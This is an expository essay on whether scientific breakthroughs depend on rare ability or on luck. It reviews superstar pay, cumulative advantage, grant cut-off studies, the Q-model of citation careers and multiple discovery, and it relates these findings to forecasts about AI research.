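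The economist Sherwin Rosen described this superstar effect in 1981. It occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger quantity of lesser work cannot easily replace it. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and received far more reward and attention than the runner-up. Two slower sprinters together could not have matched him. The effect of market size is also visible in ordinary pay statistics. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor. A truck driver can drive only one truck at a time, and drivers at the 90th percentile earn only 1.4 times as much as the median driver.

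Epoch AI finds both conditions in AI research. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one improvement can reach all of them. Companies also have too little compute to test every idea. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they all find the same two insights.

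In a made-up example, each insight is worth $20 million to the company, and very good researchers are common enough to hire for $1 million each. The company can pay the superstar up to $21 million and be no worse off than if it hired one of them. The superstar could then earn 21 times as much for finding one and a half times as many insights. This premium would shrink if more people as good as the superstar became available, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote.

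The example depends heavily on the very good researchers all finding the same insights. If two of them worked independently and each found a random two of the ten, they would find 3.6 different insights on average, more than the superstar's three, so the company should hire the pair. But if the superstar's advantage is in choosing which ten experiments to run, a second researcher is less of a substitute, because hiring another person doesn't give the company ten more experiments.

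Other factors raise pay without raising ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize will pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning, possibly more than the research is worth to society. Epoch AI also mentions that companies may misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

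Differences in quality may still be large, but nobody can work them out from pay alone. This matters for forecasts about AI, because a hundredfold difference in quality would make an AI copy of a top researcher much more useful than a copy of an average one. If most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect, a copy of an average researcher would be a much better substitute for a top one than the salaries suggest.

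### Early success that feeds on itself

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* summarises his reasoning. Researchers tend to choose what to read by the author's reputation, so two papers of equal merit receive unequal recognition. Recognition then helps its recipient do more work, which brings further recognition, a process called cumulative advantage.

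*And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares the process to compound interest, but the comparison can mislead. If two researchers' resources both grow by 7% a year, the one who starts with 10% more still has 10% more after 30 years, although the gap in money is much wider. The percentage lead grows only if the leader's resources grow faster, or if the two compete for the same rewards and chance decides who wins the early ones.

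Competition for citations can produce very large gaps between equally good papers. Suppose two such papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to either paper with a probability equal to that paper's current share of citations. Every split of the next 1,000 citations is then equally likely, so 900 to 100 is as likely as 500 to 500. The chance that one paper gets at least 900 of them is about 20%. If a fair coin decided each citation instead, the split would nearly always be closer than 550 to 450.

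The historian of science Derek de Solla Price extended this idea to a growing literature in 1976. In his model, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to its current number of citations plus one. If the average paper cites *m* others, citation counts develop a Pareto tail with α = 1 + 1/*m*. With ten references per paper, α is 1.1, which makes the tail very heavy even though every paper in the model is equally good.

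### Running history eight times

A model of this kind shows what could happen, but nobody can rerun history to check whether a famous paper would become famous again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts were able to run a similar test with music, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality, at least for this audience. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

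In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a random arrangement with their download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was more unequal in the second experiment than in the first. Success also became harder to predict. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, although the worlds had the same songs, the same starting conditions and the same kind of people. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

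Salganik and colleagues used these results to criticise Rosen's superstar theory, which assumes that people know how good each product is and that quality determines success. The theory can explain why hits are so much more successful than other songs, but not why experts fail to predict them. In the experiment, some of the extra success of the best songs came from people following one another's choices.

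In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), two of the researchers later reversed the popularity ranking in an online music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Science differs from this market because researchers have training that music listeners lack, and because they can sometimes check whether a result is true. A method that doesn't work will disappoint the people who adopt it, however many others have cited it. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets have publicity and critics, and because their participants could not exchange opinions. Science has its own forms of publicity, criticism and discussion. Somebody who sorts papers by citation count and reads from the top is in a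 similar position to a participant in the second experiment.

### Researchers who narrowly won or lost

Cumulative advantage is hard to measure in real careers because people who succeed early may simply be better. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, addressed this problem by studying the early-career grants of €250,000 that the Dutch national research council gives to recent PhDs. The council ranks proposals by review score and funds only those above a cut-off. The researchers compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers, whose scores were nearly identical, so luck largely decided who got the money.

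Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the table showed no such jump, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the one at the cut-off.

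Part of the difference arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won the grant, well short of the winners' 26%. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

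*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science…*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), gives more weight to the discouragement of unsuccessful applicants. RoRI analysed more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in four countries. Early winners did better later everywhere, mainly because they applied more often, not because reviewers favoured them. This is still cumulative advantage, but a funder could reduce it quite cheaply by telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

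A setback could also have the opposite effect. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) sets out how failure may teach researchers something, make them work harder, or drive out the less determined ones. RoRI found little robust evidence that failure makes people stronger. Rejected applicants who reapplied did have higher citation impact than those funded the first time, but people are more likely to reapply if their research has gone well since the rejection.

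The most important result for the rare-ability argument is one that Bol and colleagues did not find. At the cut-off there was no jump in publications, in citations or in the h-index, a measure that combines the two. The grant brought its winners more money and better jobs but no detectable increase in scientific output. Studies elsewhere have found much the same:

- Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 applicants who had reached the last stage of competitions run by the UK's Medical Research Council. Winners later had more research income but did not publish more or receive more citations overall, although the women among them did receive more citations than unsuccessful women. The study had no cut-off to exploit, so it adjusted for recorded differences such as age and earlier funding, which is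 less reliable.
- Jacob and Lefgren, whose work Stavropoulou and Viney cite, studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years.

So cumulative advantage explains who gets grants and professorships better than it explains who has good ideas. Amodei observed that the same people keep making major discoveries, and this result makes that pattern somewhat harder to attribute to early funding. But average output is a poor test of whether funding leads to breakthroughs, because few grant holders ever make one and a study of this size could easily miss an effect on those few. We also can't infer much from a €250,000 grant about the advantage of running a large laboratory for 20 years.

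The distribution of results also gives some evidence about how far advantage accumulates. Zhukov and colleagues reasoned that if early winners pulled away without limit, totals should follow a power law, with one or two people holding a large share. They fitted three kinds of distribution to the grants held by 1,323 computer scientists and 524 biologists, and to the pilots' victories and athletes' medals. A log-normal distribution fitted best in all five full data sets. A power law fitted best in a few shorter periods, such as among German pilots who scored their first victory in 1940, when a highly trained group faced less prepared opponents.

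The log-normal pattern is evidence against runaway advantage, but it cannot distinguish multiplied skill from multiplied luck. It has been interpreted as skill accumulating through repeated and fairly open competition. However, in the *Talent vs Luck* model, people with equal, perfect talent also end up with log-normal capital, because lucky events multiply it.

### When the most successful are not the most able

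The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the most successful people may not be the most able on average, even when both luck and ability contribute to success. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain why in *A normative theory of luck*. Extreme results come mostly from settings where early success strongly reinforces itself, and ability matters least in those settings.

Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each person's result is their ability plus luck. Half the people work in a quiet field, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half in a fashionable field, where it has a standard deviation of 3. Average ability is about 0.6 among people with a result of 1 and about 0.8 among those with a result of 2. But it is only about 0.4 among those with a result of 4, because hardly anyone in the quiet field reaches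 4 and so nearly all of them work in the fashionable field.

Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related paradox, in which the average skill of those who survive repeated selection can rise at first and then fall.

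The reversal happens only when settings differ more in how strongly they amplify luck than people differ in ability. If everyone in the example worked in the same field, average ability would rise steadily with results. The mathematical olympiad contestants in the first section took the same examination, which leaves little room for early luck to build on itself, and their scores predicted later citations all the way up the scale. Denrell and Liu's result is therefore mainly a warning against comparing people across fields, since the star of a fashionable field may be less able than a moderately successful researcher in a quiet one.

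### What citations, prizes and pay measure

Each of these processes affects one of the usual measures of an idea's value. Citations are the most common measure, and Liu and Tsay tested them by showing academics pairs of articles from leading journals and asking which was better. In management, 680 people cast 6,254 votes, and in psychology, 943 people cast 3,524. Articles with more citations tended to win more votes, with correlations of 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology, so citations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in votes in management and a seventh in psychology.

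In management, the relationship even reversed between about 250 and 400 citations, where articles with more citations received fewer votes. Liu and Tsay reproduced this dip with a model in which each author chooses what to cite partly by quality and partly by earlier citations. When earlier citations strongly influenced these choices, mediocre papers with a lucky start could become fairly popular, but only good papers with a lucky start reached the very top. So in this model, the most cited papers deserve their position more than the moderately successful ones below them.

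The survey was exploratory. The researchers chose most of the articles because they were the most cited in their journals, and correlations tend to be lower when a sample contains few ordinary cases. The voters had presumably heard of the famous papers, which could have pushed the correlation up. The results support using citations to distinguish important papers from unimportant ones, but not to decide that a paper with 400 citations is better than one with 250.

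Prizes have a different problem, because they change what they are supposed to measure. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021) compared 11,539 prizewinning topics with similar topics that had not won, and found that the prizewinning topics grew much faster after the prize. A historian who later sees a prizewinning idea at the centre of a large field may credit the idea with growth that the prize helped to cause.

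The same feedback affects funding, which is also highly concentrated. According to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* (2026), the top 1% of researchers hold about 10% of NIH research project funding, and an applicant's institution and past awards affect reviewers' judgement. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) accepts that better researchers should receive more funding, but argues that feedback exaggerates the real differences between researchers.

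Pay is the least suitable of these measures because it rewards a person rather than an idea, and companies usually agree on it before the person has had the idea.

Popularity can create real differences in the value of ideas, because an idea's value depends partly on how many people use it. Biologists who study the fruit fly benefit from a century of other people's data, techniques and breeding stocks. A different insect might have served nearly as well in 1910, but it would not now. In such a case cumulative advantage creates real value, and step 1 of the rare-ability argument is true. But choosing the fruit fly did not require an ability that nobody else had, so the case is also evidence against step 2.

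### One missing skill

Multiplying skills together also gives the rare-ability argument some support, because one serious weakness can cancel many strengths. In Shockley's original formula, a weakness has to be extreme to matter much. Someone twice as good as a colleague at seven abilities is still ahead with only a hundredth of the colleague's ability at the eighth. But many research steps have a ceiling. Once a program runs without errors or a paper is clear, doing that step better adds little, so it can't make up for much weakness elsewhere.

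A person with a 70% chance of success at each of eight steps would complete all of them about 6% of the time. An AI system that never fails at seven of the steps but has only a 1% chance at the eighth would succeed 1% of the time. It would succeed about a sixth as often as the person, despite being better at seven of the eight steps. If the weak step is choosing a worthwhile problem, this is a stronger form of the argument that Iyer and a co-author make about research taste.

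However, the skill an AI system is weak in may be common among humans. For example, most competent researchers can notice that a result is too good to be true, or remember why an approach failed last month. An AI system without such a skill would make few discoveries even if discoveries needed nothing exceptional from people. A lack of breakthroughs by AI is therefore not evidence that breakthroughs require genius.

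A person can also supply the missing skill. If the AI system does its seven steps perfectly and the person does the eighth with a 70% chance of success, they succeed 70% of the time, about 12 times as often as the person alone. If that step used to take an eighth of the person's working time, they can also attempt eight times as many projects and have almost 100 times as many successes. That is an upper limit, because no real system is perfect at the other seven steps and testing the extra projects may need compute or equipment that nobody has. But even a fraction of that gain would contradict the claim in step 4 that automating ordinary research won't speed progress much.

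The same arithmetic makes it risky to extrapolate from AI's past output. If developers raised a system's chance of succeeding at its weak step from 1% to 50%, the system would succeed overall 50 times as often, even if nothing else improved.

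## What research careers show about ability and luck

Records of real careers can show what a simulation of identical researchers can't: whether the same people keep doing better than their colleagues.

In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues measured the effects of luck and ability among the 2,887 physicists whose careers Daniel and Todd later drew on, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. All of the physicists had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. The researchers measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in its first ten years. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations.

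### Separating the person from the luck

In their Q-model, the impact *c* of a paper is the product of the two factors that the first section described, one personal and one due to luck:

*c* = *Q* · *p*.

The luck factor *p* is a project's potential, and its distribution is the same for all scientists. A scientist happens on a project with some potential, and how much they get out of it depends on their *Q*.

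To estimate *Q*, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log *c* = log *Q* + log *p*.

Over a long career the lucky and unlucky draws cancel out, so the average of log *p* approaches a constant, *μ*, that is the same for all scientists. Subtracting it leaves the personal part:

log *Q* = (average of log *c*) − *μ*.

For the physicists, *μ* was 0.92, so *Q* is roughly the geometric mean of a scientist's citation counts divided by 2.5. A high *Q* therefore requires many well-cited papers, and one famous paper hardly changes it. A physicist with 50 papers cited ten times each would have a *Q* just under 10% higher if one of them had been cited 1,000 times instead.

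The logarithms of *Q* and *p* both roughly follow bell curves. The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *p*. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 1.14, with 82% coming from luck (*p*) and 18% from the scientist (*Q*). A scientist whose log *Q* is one standard deviation above the median gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. A paper whose log *p* is one standard deviation above the median gets about 2.6 times as many citations as the same scientist's median paper.

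These shares apply to single papers, and luck matters much less for the average over a whole career. Among physicists with 30 papers each, the model implies that *Q* explains about 87% of the differences in average log impact. For each physicist's biggest hit, which is closer to what people mean by a breakthrough, *Q* and luck each explain about half.

"Luck" here means everything that varies between one person's papers, including effort, collaborators and the choice of problem. A scientist who deliberately takes on one very ambitious project and succeeds will look lucky in this model.

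### Why luck alone does not fit

Sinatra and colleagues also tried a model in which every paper comes from the same distribution and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model gave the wrong relationship between the number of papers a scientist wrote and the size of their biggest hit. It also couldn't explain why scientists with the biggest hits tended to have well-cited papers in the rest of their careers.

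The luck-only model's second failure was smaller than it looked. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, pointed out that they had drawn the model's curve incorrectly, by fixing the impact of the best paper and averaging that of the others instead of the reverse. Simkin's corrected curve, computed from simulated careers, is much closer to the Q-model's, although the Q-model still fits better.

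The more convincing evidence is that *Q* stays stable over a career. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* separately from the first and second halves of the career. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, most-cited paper or h-index. Ranking by number of papers worked worst.

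*Q* predicts an individual's future less precisely. Sinatra and colleagues used scientists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers. Only 71% of the actual values fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model's error estimates were right.

### When the biggest hit comes

A scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Most physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they published most of their papers then. Shuffling the citation counts among each scientist's papers gave the same pattern. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. The papers just before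 and after a scientist's most cited one were no better than usual.

This rule is consistent with breakthroughs needing rare ability. It shows that a scientist's chance of success with each paper stays much the same throughout a career, which would also be true of a scientist with a constant and very rare gift. The rule counts against the idea that people need decades of experience, or youth, to have their best ideas.

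The timing of researchers' most cited papers isn't always random. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics from five years before they received tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. Their most cited papers tended to come before tenure. After tenure, they did more novel and risky work, and a smaller share of their papers became highly cited. The random-impact rule held in comparison groups of researchers not on a tenure track. The "luck" in the Q-model therefore depends partly on what researchers have reason to attempt.

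Big hits also come close together. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. Each of a person's three biggest successes, considered separately, fell at a random position in their career. But a scientist's two biggest hits were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive papers as expected by chance, and the figures for artists and directors were similar. A model in which each person's level stays fixed can't produce this clustering.

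Liu and colleagues could reproduce the clustering of a person's best work with a model in which each person's level rises at a random moment, stays high for a while and then falls back. Fitting the model to real careers, they found such a hot streak in 90% of scientists. Most of these scientists had only one, and it typically lasted about 3.7 years. They published no more papers than usual during the streak, but the papers did better. The 90% figure calls for some caution, because even a random sequence usually contains a stretch that looks unusually good. The evidence for the clustering itself is stronger, because Liu and colleagues compared it with shuffled careers.

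They interpreted the pattern as a temporary change in a person's creativity. They also considered that someone may stumble on a groundbreaking idea that leads to several papers. If so, a run of famous papers may come from a single lucky find. Amodei took repeated discoveries by the same people as a sign of skill, and that inference is safer when the discoveries are years apart and on different subjects.

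### Film, music and software

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the Q-model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. They measured impact by citations for papers, plays for songs, and the number of online user ratings for films and books. Luck explained slightly more than half of the variance in every field, from 50.7% for classical and hip-hop musicians to 55.5% for astronomers.

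Their figures for physicists imply that luck explains 54% of the variance, while the 2016 study's figures imply 82%. The studies used different databases and selected careers differently, which was evidently enough to change the share attributed to the individual researcher from less than a fifth to almost half.

Open-source software is a harder test, because many people may contribute to one project and its success depends on whether other programs use it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, reconstructed careers from ten years of public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. For about 908,000 people whose projects publish software packages, they counted how many other packages came to depend on each project. In their main analysis, they took this count five years after the person's first contribution and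 split the credit among contributors. The biggest hit again came at a nearly random point in a person's career, though slightly more often near the start.

Ibrahim and Zaki then tried to separate a permanent personal effect from momentum, in which one success helps the next for a while. A permanent effect should link a person's works however far apart they are, whereas momentum should fade. They therefore measured the correlation *r* between works *k* places apart in a career and fitted the curve

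*r*(*k*) = *A* + *B* · *ρ*^*k*,

where *ρ* is less than 1. The second term shrinks as *k* grows and represents momentum. The constant *A* represents the permanent effect, and it came to 0.25, which means that lasting differences between people explain about a quarter of the variance in impact. To find how much of the persistence in impact is permanent, Ibrahim and Zaki divided *A* by *A* + *B*. The result was 0.19, so they attributed about a fifth of the persistence to the person and the rest to momentum.

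The quarter is more trustworthy than the fifth, because the fifth depends on *A* + *B*. That sum is the value of the curve at *k* = 0, where no pair of works exists, and it comes to about 1.3 in the published figures, although no correlation can exceed 1. In the main analysis, the momentum term fades so quickly that the permanent term dominates the curve at every observable distance. Ibrahim and Zaki also call the split unsettled, but because their data on dependencies have a gap between 2020 and 2022 that they had to fill by interpolation. When they left out the interpolated values, the permanent share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other.

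The following table compares how much of the variance in the log impact of single works the stable personal factor explains.

| Careers | Measure of impact | Personal share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | Citations in ten years | 18% | Sinatra and colleagues |
| Physicists | Citations in ten years | 46% | Janosov and colleagues |
| Theoretical computer scientists | Citations in ten years | 48% | Janosov and colleagues |
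| Film directors | Number of ratings | 48% | Janosov and colleagues |
| Classical musicians | Number of plays | 49% | Janosov and colleagues |
| Open-source programmers | Dependent packages | 25% | Ibrahim and Zaki |

Ibrahim and Zaki also looked for a change after the arrival of AI coding tools, which might help weaker programmers catch up or might help the leaders most. Among 421 people with careers on both sides of January 2023, the permanent share rose from 0.29 to 0.38. This was about 0.04 larger than the rise in an earlier group that had simply grown older, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23. The study therefore cannot rule out that the tools made lasting differences between people considerably more or less important. Ibrahim and Zaki also could not tell who had used AI.

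### What the personal factor measures

*Q* includes anything that stays with a person and affects how well their work does, not only talent. A physicist who spends a whole career at a famous university, for example, will have its advantages for every paper. Sinatra and colleagues wrote that they did not know how far *Q* depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected such things. Ibrahim and Zaki prefer the term "positional advantage", partly because earlier studies found that programmers' acceptance rates on GitHub varied with their country and apparent gender.

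Christopher Nolan has the highest *Q* of the directors in the film data, at 1,719. Michael Curtiz has a *Q* of 4.8, and Janosov and colleagues attribute the success of his film *Casablanca* to luck. But they counted ratings by users of the Internet Movie Database, who presumably watch more recent films than old ones, and Curtiz, who also directed *Mildred Pierce*, died in 1962. His low *Q* may be due more to the age of the audience than to a lack of ability.

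Simkin goes further and argues that reputation alone could produce something like *Q*. Earlier work on misprints repeated across reference lists had suggested that researchers copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. The simulation assigned the first citations at random. In each later round, nine tenths of the new citations were copies of existing ones and the rest were self-citations. Citations to scientists who already had many citations in total were more likely to be copied.

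In more than half of the simulations, a scientist wrote at least three of the 25 most cited papers, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if citations were purely random. The spreads of *Q* and *p* also resembled those of the real physicists. So an analyst who fitted the Q-model to the simulated scientists would find lasting differences in "ability" where none exist.

The simulation doesn't show that real scientists are equally talented. All 25 papers appear at the same moment, so it can't explain why *Q* in the first half of a career matches *Q* in the second. If *Q* were mainly reputation, it should rise as a scientist becomes better known, but Sinatra and colleagues found no systematic rise. This finding isn't conclusive either, because *Q* would also be stable if reputation formed early and then levelled off.

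Simkin also compared citations with prizes in mathematics. Only six of the 22 Abel Prize winners (27%) are among the 100,000 most cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not one of them. But just 0.93% of all mathematicians are on that list, so Simkin accepts that citations must reflect something more than chance.

### Ability before the career begins

Avoiding this problem requires a measure of ability from before people have scientific reputations. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad in *Invisible Geniuses*. They followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians. Higher scorers later received more citations, as the first section described. Each extra point out of 42 was also associated with 2.6% more publications and a one-percentage-point higher chance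 of a PhD in mathematics. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

The differences were largest for the rarest achievements. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics programme. The gap in papers and citations was much smaller. Only around ten participants (about 0.2%) won a Fields Medal, so the figure of 50 is very uncertain. Even so, it is the most direct support for step 2 in these studies, because it suggests that ability matters more for exceptional work than for routine work.

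A fiftyfold difference in prizes needn't mean a huge difference in ability, however, because a moderate advantage makes a larger relative difference at higher levels of impact. Suppose that one group's papers typically have three times the impact of everybody else's, with the same spread as among the physicists. The group's papers are about four times as likely as other papers to exceed the level that one in ten of the other papers reach, and about 36 times as likely to exceed the level that one in 10,000 reach.

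Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean the ability to solve problems as a teenager, whether it comes from nature or practice. They add that people can become excellent mathematicians without doing well in math contests. Exams probably resemble research more in mathematics than in any other field, so such a test might predict less in biology or machine learning.

Their other main result is that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. The citation gap is about as large as the gap between participants whose scores differ by 12 or 13 points. Some of the gap between countries might have harmless causes. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder to reach the same score, or cared more about using the contest to get into a good university. But poorer countries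 also have worse universities, and talented people there may have to choose a career that pays sooner.

These people had already reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, so many others with the same potential presumably never got that far. Great mathematicians may be rare partly because few people with the ability had the chance to use it. According to step 2, breakthroughs are scarce because able minds are scarce, but this part of the shortage comes from a lack of opportunity.

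Family background has an even larger effect on who becomes an inventor. Agarwal and Gaule cite *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), in which Bell and colleagues found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. Math scores in third grade, at about age eight, also predicted who would later hold patents. In Finland, Aghion and colleagues found only a fairly weak link between scores on a visuospatial intelligence test and becoming an inventor.

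The tenfold gap is larger than the one Agarwal and Gaule found between countries, but they point out that Bell and colleagues studied all children, while Olympiad contestants have already overcome many obstacles. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in ability between richer and poorer children. Most patents are far from breakthroughs, so these results are better evidence about who gets into research than about who makes its greatest discoveries.

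### How rare the authors of top papers are

A lasting personal factor supports step 2 only if very few people have enough of it. The Q-model gives an estimate for physicists. If a paper does better than all but one in 10,000, its author probably has an above-average *Q*, but luck varies more than *Q* and so explains more of the paper's success. With the 2016 figures, the typical author of such a paper is in the top 6% of physicists, or about 160 of the 2,887. Luck as good as the paper's is much rarer, at about one draw in 2,600. Ability plays a larger role with the figures from Janosov and colleagues, and the typical author is in the top 0.6%, or about 17 physicists.

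A physicist with a *Q* of 10 gets about four times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, and the fitted curve implies that about four of the 2,887 are at that level. If such a physicist wrote 50 papers, the best one would typically get as many citations as the best paper from a group of about 80 median physicists who wrote 50 each.

A stronger version of step 2 could be true without showing up in these data, because everyone in the sample had kept publishing for 20 years. People who lacked the ability for physics had mostly left or never started, so *Q* probably varies more in the whole population than in the sample. An ability that is common among established physicists may still be rare among people in general, and a machine would need at least as much of it as those physicists have.

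Second, the Q-model assumes that ability multiplies impact and never acts as a threshold. If some discoveries were beyond the median physicist, they would appear in these data as a few more highly cited papers, and in the model they would count as the result of a high *Q* and good luck. Discoveries on the scale of general relativity are too few to fit a curve to. The career records therefore support a weak form of step 2, in which ability makes a breakthrough several times more likely, but they don't show that only a few people could have made it.

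## Timing: discoveries that several people were about to make

We can learn how many people could have made a discovery by looking for others who did. Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone in 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call these multiple discoveries, or multiples, and call a discovery that only one person or team makes a singleton.

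In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of almost 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, gathered mostly from histories of science. By 1961 Robert Merton, who later described the Matthew effect, had collected 264. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that such cases suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn their attention to the problem. He noted that many people had also reached this explanation independently.

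Merton's 1961 paper had made the bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation. For example, Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and other scientists later found them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke mentions another of Merton's arguments, that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect somebody else to get there soon. Merton's main claim is hard to disprove, though, because he could count any singleton as a multiple that the first publication cut short.

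Lemley (2012), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, came to a similar view of technology. Surveys of hundreds of significant inventions found that almost all of them came from two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors, which are weak evidence of rare ability. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives more recent examples. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), infers from the number of such cases that multiple invention can't be particularly rare.

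### One theorem in Toronto and Moscow

A case from computer science shows how several people can approach the same discovery from different directions. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether a logical formula, built from statements that can each be true or false, is true for at least one combination of those values. Checking one combination is quick, but *n* statements have 2^*n* combinations. In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many in scheduling, routing and design.

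Leonid Levin, a recent graduate in Moscow, independently found a theorem roughly equivalent to Cook's. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes the earlier work each could build on. Cook had studied at Harvard, where Michael Rabin and Alan Cobham were developing the theory of algorithms. Levin was a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, who had found a way to measure the complexity of information. That was also a multiple discovery, since Ray Solomonoff had done the same earlier in the United States. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had also built up a large body of work on optimisation since the war.

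Others were also close to proving Cook's theorem. Jack Edmonds was working seventy miles from Toronto, and Whitty thinks he "would have or could have discovered the same result". Whitty says much the same of Richard Karp, who had recently been Cook's colleague at Berkeley. If Cook had chosen a different problem in 1971, someone else would probably have proved the theorem within a few years.

### The Poisson model

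The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who spent a decade compiling a list of 1,434 multiples, studied them with a simple probability model. Suppose that *n* researchers could each make a certain discovery, and each has a small, independent chance *p* of doing so. The average number of times somebody makes it is then *m* = *np*. The chance that everybody misses it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*m*). The chance that exactly *k* people make it follows the Poisson distribution:

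*e*^(−*m*) · *m*^*k* / *k*!

At *m* = 1, nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person makes it 37% of the time, and two or more people make it 26% of the time. So someone makes the discovery 63% of the time, and about 42% of those discoveries are multiples.

| Average number of discoverers, *m* | Nobody | One | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
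| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

Multiples can therefore be common in a field that still misses many of the discoveries within its reach. At *m* = 1, multiples make up 42% of the discoveries made, but the field misses more than a third of those it could have made. Discoveries become nearly inevitable only when *m* reaches about 5.

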